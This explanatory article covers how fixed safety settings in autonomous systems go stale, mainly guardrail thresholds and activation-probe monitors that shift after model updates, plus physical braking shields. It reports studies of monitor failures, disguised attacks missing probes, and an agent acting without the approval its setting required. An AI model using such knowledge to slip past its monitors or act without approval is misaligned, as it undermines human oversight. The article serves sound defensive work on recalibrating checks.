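# Safety settings that are fixed once and go out of date in long-lived autonomous systems

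## What a safety setting is and how its value is chosen

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person approving each step. Examples include warehouse robots and software agents that answer customers, book travel or change code. A safety setting is a value or rule that limits what such a system does or determines when it warns, stops or asks. People usually choose the setting around the time of deployment and tend not to change it afterward.

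Most things around a fixed safety setting change over time. The vendor (the company that makes the system or one of its components) ships new software. The operator (the organisation or person that runs the system and is responsible for its settings day to day) finds new jobs for the system, and different people start using it. A value that was right in the first month can be wrong in the third year. A setting is stale when nobody has changed it but it no longer has the effect that people chose it for. Retuning means choosing a new value and checking that it works.

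### Five kinds of setting

Of all the kinds of safety setting, researchers have measured score thresholds most closely. Many AI systems run behind a guardrail, a separate check that flags or blocks inputs, outputs or actions. The guardrail gives each case a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, OpenAI offers developers a free service that rates a text between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence. In its guide to the service, *Moderation*, OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so the operator chooses the threshold.

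A physical limit caps a physical quantity, such as the speed of a delivery robot on a pavement. A permission list names what a system may and may not do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial AI agents and found that the Claude chatbot offers three choices for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval".

"Needs approval" is also a rule for asking a human. A simpler rule would be to require the owner's approval for any purchase above 50 euros. Choosing a rule includes choosing when to ask. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations partway through a task to a single one at the end. The label on such a rule can also be misleading. Michael and Roesner watched Claude create an email draft without asking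 while "Needs approval" was selected, apparently because a language model had reviewed the action instead of the user.

Time limits end a permission or an activity after a set period, such as eight hours for an access key. Leaving them out is a well-known fault. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, lists credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires as one of its six recurring patterns.

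### Setting a threshold

Suppose an operator puts a guardrail in front of a customer-service agent. The guardrail scores every incoming message, with higher scores for more suspicious messages and no fixed maximum. The operator scores 1,000 messages that staff have read and found harmless, and the tenth-highest score is 82. If the guardrail flags every message that scores 82 or above, it flags 10 of the 1,000 (ignoring ties). This gives a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a check flags, of 1%.

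Next the operator scores 200 messages that staff have judged harmful, and 150 of them reach 82. The true-positive rate, the share of harmful cases that a check flags, is therefore 75%. The two rates together, 1% and 75%, are the operating point of the guardrail at that threshold. The harmless messages fixed the threshold, and the catch rate is whatever came out. An operator who finds 75% too low can move the threshold down and pay for it in false alarms:

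| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged, of 1,000 | Harmful messages flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 2 (0.2%) | 120 (60%) |
| 82 | 10 (1%) | 150 (75%) |
| 72 | 30 (3%) | 168 (84%) |
| 62 | 60 (6%) | 180 (90%) |

The false-positive rate at 82 is based on only ten messages, so the setting is approximate from its first day. Even if tomorrow's harmless messages come from exactly the same source as the 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

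Builders of guardrails often quote a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a check scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold, which is 82 in the example. The example's 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages form 200,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. If the harmful message has the higher score in 194,000 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.97. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect check would give 1.

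Suppose a new version of the guardrail adds 10 points to every score. No pair changes order, so the AUROC is still 0.97. But a message that used to score 72 now scores 82, and the guardrail flags 30 harmless messages instead of 10. It fails closed, meaning it has become stricter than intended and blocks or stops too much. If the new version subtracts 10 points instead, the guardrail fails open, meaning it has become more permissive than intended and lets through what it should stop. The catch rate drops from 75% to 60%. False alarms also fall from 10 to 2, so an operator who only hears complaints about false alarms could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

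(Security engineers also use "fail closed" for a design principle, that a system in doubt should refuse. Here it names an unwanted result, since nobody decided on the extra strictness.)

A target false-positive rate of 1% is fairly common in research; Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, use it for guardrails whose thresholds stay frozen while the underlying model changes. Other teams start from how many false alarms their customers will tolerate. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who query a company's internal directory to map its network. Its builders chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while causing, on average, fewer than one false alarm per customer per day. On their validation data, that gave a true-positive rate of 57% and a false-positive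 rate of 8%. The 8% rate is far above 1%, but it produces few alarms when there are few harmless cases to check, and one false alarm a day at that rate implies only about a dozen per customer. The builders also had further filters downstream and wanted the first stage to flag cases broadly.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states while it processes a prompt, which Google DeepMind's team trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack.

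At the threshold this produced, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story. The same threshold therefore has a different operating point for each kind of traffic, and a quoted operating point means little without the set of cases it was measured on. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a larger language model classifies those that score between the thresholds. Passing about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave a lower error than using either model alone, though the error bars were wide.

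### What a value takes for granted

The threshold of 82 is right only while certain things hold, and they fall under the component, the surroundings, the users and the purpose.

The component has to keep giving the same message the same score, but vendors do not promise this. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, and that policies built on those scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a replacement model and described its scores as calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match a category. Such scores are better, but the change is a reason to recheck any cut-off that an operator had tuned on the old ones.

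The threshold works as intended only if future harmless messages resemble the 1,000 used to set it. A target stated as a count, such as one false alarm per customer per day, also depends on the volume of traffic. Physical limits depend on the surroundings too. A speed that is safe for a robot on a dry, half-empty pavement may not be safe on an icy one outside a school.

Users want different safety settings, and what they want changes over time. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer who books through a small specialist agency, and too loose for one who never wants the details to leave the machine. Letting each user set the rule helps, but users may later want to change it. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly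 let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals update their rules based on the user's decisions to allow or deny an action, but provide no way to undo the update. Michael and Roesner object that such designs treat a single decision as valid in all future circumstances.

Purpose is the easiest of these to overlook because it can change while every measurement stays the same. Suppose the customer-service agent began by answering questions about opening hours, and the operator later lets it issue refunds. The messages and scores are the same, and the guardrail still catches 75% of harmful messages, but the quarter it misses can now cost money. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes one of its patterns as autonomy or approval settings that are too permissive for the systems and effects within reach. An approval rule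 that nobody has edited may start to fit that description when the agent is connected to one more system.

A setting goes stale when any one of these assumptions fails. An operator can write them down in an assumption record, which is a note of what had to be true for the setting to be right and what would show that the setting is no longer right.

### Faults that resemble a stale setting

If a robot's brake pads wear thin, its stopping distance grows and its speed limit becomes unsafe. The sensible repair is to replace the pads, which makes the old limit safe again. When a setting is stale, however, every part may still be working as its maker intended, with no faulty part to replace.

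A guardrail's model can also become worse at its task, so that harmful messages no longer score above harmless ones. The AUROC then falls, and no threshold will restore the old operating point. In the ten-point example, the ranking was intact, so moving the threshold from 82 to 92 would have restored the old operating point. In real cases, the scores can shift and the ranking can worsen at the same time.

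In IT, configuration drift is the gradual departure of machines from their recorded configuration. It happens when, for example, somebody opens a network port during an emergency and forgets to close it, or one server in forty misses a change. The intended configuration hasn't changed, so restoring the recorded values fixes the problem. A setting becomes stale when it stays the same but the appropriate value changes. The value on the machine still matches the value on record, so a tool that compares the two won't detect the problem.

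Some settings are wrong from the start. The Gemini probe missed 42% of disguised attacks in its first evaluation. That weakness may be serious, but it did not come from the setting going out of date.

### The early statement from Google

The problem has been discussed in machine learning since at least 2015, when Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned systems are quick to build but expensive to keep running. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the later work caused by having moved fast. A university textbook chapter, *Technical Debt*, calls the article "very influential".

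Sculley and colleagues discuss this problem under the heading "Fixed Thresholds in Dynamic Systems". A model often needs a threshold to decide whether to act, such as whether to mark an email as spam or show an advertisement. Engineers commonly picked that threshold by hand to get a good trade-off between precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and recall (the true-positive rate). If the model then updates on new data, they wrote, the old threshold may be invalid, and updating many thresholds across many models by hand is "time-consuming and brittle". They proposed learning each threshold through a simple evaluation on held-out data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. A program can repeat the evaluation and produce a new threshold whenever the model changes.

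They credited the remedy to an earlier system at Google. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how that system used a large set of models to find and block fraudulent or harmful advertisements. The team frequently retrained dozens or hundreds of these models, and sent advertisements that the models could not classify with confidence to human experts. Resetting thresholds by hand plausibly went badly at that scale, but readers have to take this on trust, because the 2015 paper reports engineers' experience and gives no count of how often an old threshold turned out invalid or of the hours spent resetting them.

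Sculley and colleagues also complained in the paper that engineers store thresholds as bare numbers, without recording what they are or which model they belong to. They recommended "action limits", which cap how many actions a system may take, such as placing bids or marking messages as spam. Hitting the cap should trigger an alarm and a human investigation. An action limit is a sensible backstop, but it is also a number that somebody picks with a normal day in mind.

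The practice has carried over almost unchanged from the spam filters and advertising models of 2015 to the guardrails of language models. Kramár and colleagues followed the 2015 paper's recommendation and used validation data to choose the threshold. They set the weights in their method by hand, at 50, 5 and 2, to reflect how much worse they considered one error than another. An operator can get a new threshold by rerunning the evaluation after every software update, but the rerun cannot detect whether a missed attack has become more harmful since the team chose the weights.

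## How a software update moves a fixed threshold

A threshold is a point on the score scale of one particular model. When the vendor replaces the model, the operator's threshold stays the same but the scores change. In the earlier example, every score moved by the same 10 points. Real updates can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together, and they can change the scores of harmful and harmless messages by different amounts.

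### A worked example with bell curves

As an invented example, suppose that a guardrail's scores for harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and its scores for harmful messages follow one with a mean of 3 and the same spread. Then 1% of harmless messages and 75% of harmful messages score above a threshold of 2.326. The AUROC is 0.98.

Then the vendor ships a new version, and the operator leaves the threshold at 2.326:

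| What the update does to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Adds 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.98 |
| Multiplies by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.98 |
| Multiplies by 0.8 | 0.18% | 54% | 0.98 |

As with the ten-point shift, no pair of messages changes order, so the AUROC stays the same. But with 100,000 harmless messages a day, adding 0.5 raises the number of daily false alarms from 1,000 to 3,400.

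When scores rise, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of 0.5 standard deviations multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8. This is because the bell curve falls so steeply in its tail that even a small shift can push several times as many messages over the threshold. Busy services need low false-positive rates, so they tend to use the strict thresholds where the relative increase is largest.

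### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

A guardrail that reads only users' messages gives the same message the same score until its own vendor updates it. An activation probe also depends on the model whose hidden states it reads. These states are long lists of numbers, and a linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. After the model is updated, the same prompt produces different hidden states, so the same weights produce a different score.

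Shire and Kim measured how far this moves a threshold in practice. For each test, they took a public language model and trained a linear probe on its hidden states for 3,200 prompts, about half of them harmful. They used another 800 prompts to choose which layer the probe would read. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts scored at or above it. They then replaced the model with its published successor, without changing the probe or the threshold, and scored a fresh set of prompts through both models. They counted a test as failing closed if the false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if it fell to half or less. Otherwise, they counted the threshold as having held.

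They ran this on 16 updates, two of them with two different prompt collections, which makes 18 tests. Phase 1 had seven updates, all starting from base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Six went from a base model to its instruction-following ("instruct") version, and one from the Llama 3 base model to Llama 3.1. Phase 2 had nine updates, of which four were new releases of instruct models and five were steps in the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

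| | Failed closed | Failed open | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (9 tests) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 2 (9 tests) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Seven of the 18 tests give an idea of the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
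| OLMo 2 7B, first step of instruction training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tülu 3 8B, a later training step | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise came with the Mistral base-to-instruct update, where the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of their harmless prompts.) On a hypothetical day with 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the update would have increased the number of harmful prompts caught from 40 to 79 and the number of false alarms from 1,010 to 15,120. Few operators would knowingly choose that trade. The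 true-positive rate rose in all ten tests that failed closed, so the harm in those tests was extra false alarms, not missed attacks.

The only fail-open case was the update of Mistral 7B Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false-positive rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier value, and the true-positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. A vendor who reported the AUROC before and after each update would have reported almost no change, whether detection had doubled or halved.

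A threshold can also hold on average but fail on one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.17 times the old rate, which counts as holding. But on a set of safe questions worded like dangerous ones, the same probe at the same threshold raised 2.2 times as many flags as before the update.

#### How much weight the counts can bear

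Thresholds set on 1,000 prompts miss a 1% target by chance even before an update, so Shire and Kim also checked whether the miss was clearly larger afterward. At the 1% target, it was clearly larger after two of the seven Phase 1 updates (Mistral and Gemma 2) on their main prompt collection. The more moderate rises, of two or three times, are about as large as the error from a small calibration set. At a 5% target, where chance misses are smaller, the miss was clearly larger after six of the seven updates.

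The damage looks milder at the 5% target when counted by doubling and halving. Five of the 18 tests failed closed, one failed open and 12 held. This fits the arithmetic of the tail. The five tests that moved from "failed closed" to "held" had risen by a factor of only two or three at the 1% target, so a small reduction in that factor was enough to bring them under the cut-off. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first scores and sorted the 18 tests only after all the scores were in, so the counts describe these tests and don't confirm a prediction.

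Phase 1 had eight failures and Phase 2 had three, but this does not prove that instruction training causes the failures, because the phases differed in too many other ways. In Phase 1 both models received the bare prompt, while in Phase 2 the instruct models received it in their own chat format. The prompt collections, the number of prompts used to set each threshold and the way the probe averaged the hidden states also differed, and no written rule governed the choice of updates in Phase 1.

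In one variant of Phase 2, the probe read only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message. The Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 instruct update then failed open instead of closed, and the OLMo 2 update held. The variant also changed which layer the probe read, so either change could explain the difference. Still, an operator can't rely on the table to predict the direction in which their own probe will fail after an update.

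Some outside evidence supports the idea that base models are the riskier starting point. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper under review that tracks a threshold, frozen at a 5% target, through the training stages of two other models. Updates to an already trained assistant moved the threshold less than updates to the base model did.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small, specialised collection of examples, allows a more controlled comparison. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral base model on three collections, one of general instructions and two of safety examples. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target for the general instructions, and 21 and 34 times its target for the two safety collections. Contrary to their prediction, longer training did not make the damage worse.

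The geometry helps explain how so little training can do this. On average, the hidden states of harmless prompts moved almost at right angles to the direction the probe measures. But they moved a long way, and the safety examples tilted the movement slightly towards the probe's harmful side, which was enough to carry many harmless prompts over the threshold. The result comes from one training run per collection, and the collection behind the factor of 34 contained some of the test prompts. If the result holds up elsewhere, a model's guardrail deserves extra checking after an update meant to make the model safer.

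Shire and Kim used only public models with at most 9 billion parameters, built the probes and thresholds themselves, and make no claim about any deployed system. They also treat a whole published release as one "update". The Mistral release that failed open changed how the model encodes word position and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, so new weights may not be the only cause. Hardware is an unlikely cause, because running one unchanged model on two types of processor changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value. The problem also isn't limited to linear probes, since a small neural network used instead failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 tests.

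### Shift and spread explain most of the change

Shire and Kim found that two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, account for most of what an update does to the false-positive rate. They call this the two-moment model. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for the same two quantities after it. The model then gives each harmless prompt a modelled new score:

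modelled new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The harmless prompts' scores all shift to a new centre and spread out or narrow to a new width, but each prompt keeps its position relative to the others. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of these modelled scores that reach the old threshold.

In the bell-curve example, suppose an update raises the harmless mean from 0 to 0.4 and the spread from 1 to 1.2. A message now reaches the threshold of 2.326 if its old score was at least (2.326 − 0.4) / 1.2, which is 1.605. About 5.4% of harmless messages scored that high before the update. Someone who accounted for the higher mean but ignored the wider spread would expect only 2.7%.

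Shire and Kim tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer from Phase 2, and wrote down their predictions before they had any Phase 2 scores. The model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the 63 combinations. A version that accounted only for the shift did so in 46. Many of the combinations were easy to predict because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 where it had changed noticeably, the full model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17 and the shift-only version in nine.

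The model can explain a change in the false-positive rate but can't forecast one, because it uses scores taken after the update from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. It is useful in practice because it needs no harmful examples. An operator who keeps a set of harmless prompts can rescore them after an update and learn most of how the false-positive rate has changed.

### Updates that damage the ranking as well

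The AUROC barely moved in those 18 tests, but this isn't always the case. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes on two public models and measured them again after twelve kinds of update. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across four detection tasks and six layers, with five probes for each combination.

Large drops in AUROC were much more common after fine-tuning than after quantisation. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of comparisons. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights, it fell that far in 43% of comparisons, or 54% when the model had already been quantised. The AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in nearly 14% of the comparisons after fine-tuning and in none of the 840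 after quantisation.

The losses also depended on the probe's task. Probes that detect personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed what the privacy probes read.

Duan also recorded the share of harmful cases that a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate. The threshold for this measure is set to give 1% on the updated model, so the result approximates the detection rate an operator would get after resetting the threshold. The median loss was 10 percentage points for harmful requests and about 3 for the unsafe-versus-similar task. These losses are rough estimates because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means one or two prompts.

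Duan saw large falls in AUROC and Shire and Kim saw almost none, probably in part because they reported different layers. Duan counted every layer tested, while Shire and Kim's headline results come from the layer that had worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw falls of up to 0.11. The models, prompts and fine-tuning data also differ, and Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained.

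In most of Duan's cases, the updated model still contained the information but encoded it differently. A probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a less demanding repair called realignment, which uses unlabelled prompts to learn how to translate the new hidden states back into the old ones. In a smaller test grid, realignment repaired all 111 damaged cases. A case counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70.

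That standard doesn't cover the threshold. When Shire and Kim applied two kinds of realignment to their own updates, the ranking stayed sound, but the false-positive rate often missed its target. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 tests with one kind of realignment, and in six of the nine with the other. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure its false-positive rate.

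Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the particular model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each prompt by its distance from each of 300 or 600 fixed reference examples, called anchors. The distance is the angle between the prompt's hidden states and the anchor's. A new model may arrange its hidden states differently and still place a given prompt near the same anchors. The list of angles also has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can work on another without retraining.

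These anchored probes kept their AUROC better after updates than standard probes did. When moved to an entirely different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. The loss can still be noticeable. In one safety task, AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original model to 0.86 after the best-chosen transfer. Bakker and Louizos judge their probes mainly by AUROC, so it is unclear whether an old threshold would still flag 1% of harmless prompts.

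### Checks to run after an update

Duan's criteria can be used to trigger a recheck of a probe when its AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or has ended below 0.70. Shire and Kim compared this AUROC rule with several alternatives on 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer from Phase 1. The false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in roughly two-thirds of these combinations, which a good check should flag while passing the rest.

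| Check | Prompts it needs | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Labelled harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | Stored harmless | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | Stored harmless | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Stored harmless | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The estimated-rate check turns the two-moment idea into a test. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless scores, treats the scores as a bell curve and works out how much of the curve lies above the threshold T. It does this for the old model and the new one and divides:

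estimated change = Q((T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀) / σ₀)

Here Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above z. The check raises a flag if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the hypothetical update that moved the mean to 0.4 and the spread to 1.2, the result is about 5.4, so the check raises a flag.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It measures the largest gap between the two sets of scores anywhere on the scale. It flagged the most damaged cases, but also almost half of the undamaged ones. A change in the middle of the scale can trigger it even if no message crosses the threshold. An operator who gets that many needless alarms may stop acting on them.

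Counting how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold did about as well as the estimated-rate check. The small differences between the two have no error bars, and an operator who can count the prompts has little reason to prefer the formula. Both checks get some cases wrong because the stored prompts are only a sample.

Directly comparing the two models' hidden states is less useful. A common similarity measure, which equals 1 for a perfect match, never fell below 0.99 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, even though the false-positive rate more than tripled. The measure doesn't depend on the probe or the threshold.

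### Resetting the threshold

If a check shows that the rate has moved, the operator can repeat the original procedure by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the new model and picking the threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in each of the nine Phase 1 tests, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The procedure required no new labels and only one pass of 1,000 prompts through the model.

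The operator needs to have kept the prompts, because the old scores alone are no use with a new model. The prompts also have to come from the population for which the operator wants the 1% rate. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous paper on training stages reports that resetting the threshold with harmless prompts from a different source left the rate off target.

Resetting the threshold after an update can restore the false-positive rate or the true-positive rate, but not necessarily both. In the bell-curve example, suppose an update raises the scores of harmless messages by 0.5 and leaves those of harmful messages unchanged. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4% and the true-positive rate stays at 75%. Raising the threshold to 2.826 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the guardrail then catches only 57% of harmful messages. The AUROC falls from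 0.98 to 0.96, too little to trigger Duan's criteria.

Detection also fell after the Mistral base-to-instruct update. At a 1% false-positive rate, the original probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On the second prompt collection, the figure fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven tests, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. An operator who needs a particular catch rate therefore has to keep labelled harmful prompts too, and may find that no threshold on the new model achieves both that rate and the required false-positive rate.

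The sample size limits how exact a single reset can be. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples required:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error, with about 95% confidence. Keeping a 1% rate to within a tenth of its value takes 40,000 examples, and keeping it to within half takes 1,600. A 0.1% rate takes ten times as many examples in each case.

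By the same rule, a threshold set on 1,000 prompts can easily be off by around 60% in either direction. The close agreement that Shire and Kim report is an average over 1,000 random splits, but an operator has only one split. That error is still small compared with a fifteenfold rise, so a rough reset is much better than none after a bad update. If the count has risen only from ten to thirteen flagged prompts in 1,000, a new threshold may just replace one chance error with another.

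### What vendors do about it

Vendors know that their updates can make their customers' thresholds out of date. OpenAI's moderation guide includes a recalibration warning in its description of the scores, but gives no schedule for the upgrades and no procedure for recalibrating. The guide's code samples request a model called "omni-moderation-latest", a name that suggests whichever version is current. The scale of the scores may therefore change for an operator who copies a sample and adds a cut-off, even if the operator's code stays the same.

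A small change in a model's scores can change what gets blocked. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, so an operator who blocks images at 0.85 would block it. If an upgraded model gave the same frame 0.84, it would go through, even though neither score is a mistake. Customers whose vendor lets them pin a model version can put the problem off until they choose to upgrade.

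Vendors can also make the adjustment themselves before they ship an update. Berlin, who works at Cisco AI Defense, writes that retraining a security detector tends to change its scores, which "breaks downstream users of the model". Vendors retrain these detectors often because attackers keep changing their methods. Berlin proposes giving customers a translated score whose meaning stays fixed. On this scale, 0.3 stands for a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 for 0.1% and 0.7 for 0.01%.

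With each release, the vendor runs a large set of harmless examples through the new detector to find which raw score corresponds to each false-alarm rate. The vendor ships this mapping with the model in a small file. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting, because the vendor has changed the raw threshold it corresponds to. The whole scale has a fixed meaning, so if the customer also sends an alert at 0.3, that rule still works after the update.

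Berlin tested the translation on a public set of about 285,000 credit-card transactions. On transactions not used in the fitting, the false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target for targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. At a target of 0.01%, the error was 7.2%, but only 13 harmless transactions had crossed that threshold, so the true error could be much larger. The test used one fraud detector and one translation. It shows that the translation works on new data from the same source, but Berlin did not carry a customer's threshold through an actual change of model.

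The fixed scale covers only false positives. Berlin points out that a detector could lose most of its ability to catch attacks and still receive a correct translation. The vendor therefore has to compare catch rates between releases separately. The method also relies on harmless traffic changing slowly, and customers get the stated false-positive rates only if their traffic resembles the vendor's harmless examples.

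## How changes in surroundings and scale undo a setting

A safety setting can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Some of the numbers it is based on depend on the surroundings, such as how well tyres grip or what people are asking about that week, and these can change overnight. Growth in the number of machines usually has a slower effect, but a rule that fifty machines can follow without trouble may be unworkable for a thousand.

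A change in the mix of traffic is enough to undo a guardrail's setting. Suppose that 2% of the harmless prompts reaching the Gemini probe are security questions, which it flags at a rate of 6.7% instead of the usual 0.7%. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.8%. If news of a serious software flaw raises the share of security questions to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.9%. Rescoring a stored set of prompts works well after a software update, but it would not reveal this rise, because the probe still flags each kind of prompt as often as before.

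### A braking rate that no longer holds

Many physical machines rely on a shield, a filter that checks each action a controller proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. As an invented example, take a driverless delivery van whose shield keeps enough distance from any obstacle to stop in time. Ignoring reaction time, the van needs:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The van's engineers measured a braking rate of 6 m/s² on a dry road with a light load. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the shield therefore keeps 18.8 m clear. If the van can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 m to stop, but the shield still keeps only 18.8 m clear.

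| Actual braking rate | Distance needed from 15 m/s | Speed on reaching an obstacle 18.8 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | Stops 4.7 m short |
| 6 m/s² | 18.8 m | Just stops |
| 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 22 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 31 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 38 km/h |

Even if the van brakes at 5 m/s², only a sixth less than the shield assumes, it hits the obstacle at about 40% of its original speed. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and the stopping distance the shield allows is too short to include them.

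At 8 m/s², the van brakes better than the shield assumes, so it keeps more distance than it needs and may not pass through gaps that are safe. In guardrail terms, the shield then fails closed, whereas it fails open when braking gets worse.

Load and weather both change the braking rate. If the brakes can only supply a fixed force, a cargo that raises the van's total mass by half cuts the rate from 6 to 4 m/s². On a wet road, the tyres' grip usually limits braking, so stronger brakes don't help. Rain can also shorten the distance at which the van sees the obstacle. Gadd's *Handling change during operation*, a guide for engineers of self-driving cars, gives the example of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), whose range shrinks as rain gets heavier. An operator who corrects the braking rate for rain therefore also needs to correct the sensor's assumed range.

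If the engineers had assumed 3 m/s² from the start, the van would keep 37.5 m clear on a dry road, twice what it needs, and it might hardly move in a busy street.

### Collisions behind an outdated shield

In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test what happens when a shield's numbers are wrong. A small vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. A neural network that had learned by trial and error controlled the vehicle. The shield changed the network's commands only as much as needed to keep the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance.

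The shield calculated the braking distance as mass × speed² / (2 × braking force). This is the same formula as the van's, since braking force divided by mass is the braking rate. The researchers trained the controller with a mass of 1 and a maximum braking force of 2, in the simulation's own units. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the maximum braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5. For every setting, they ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes each.

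With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses, which the formula explains. At a braking force of 0.5 and the original mass, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the old shield keeps. At a mass of 1.6 and the original braking force, it needs 1.6 times as much.

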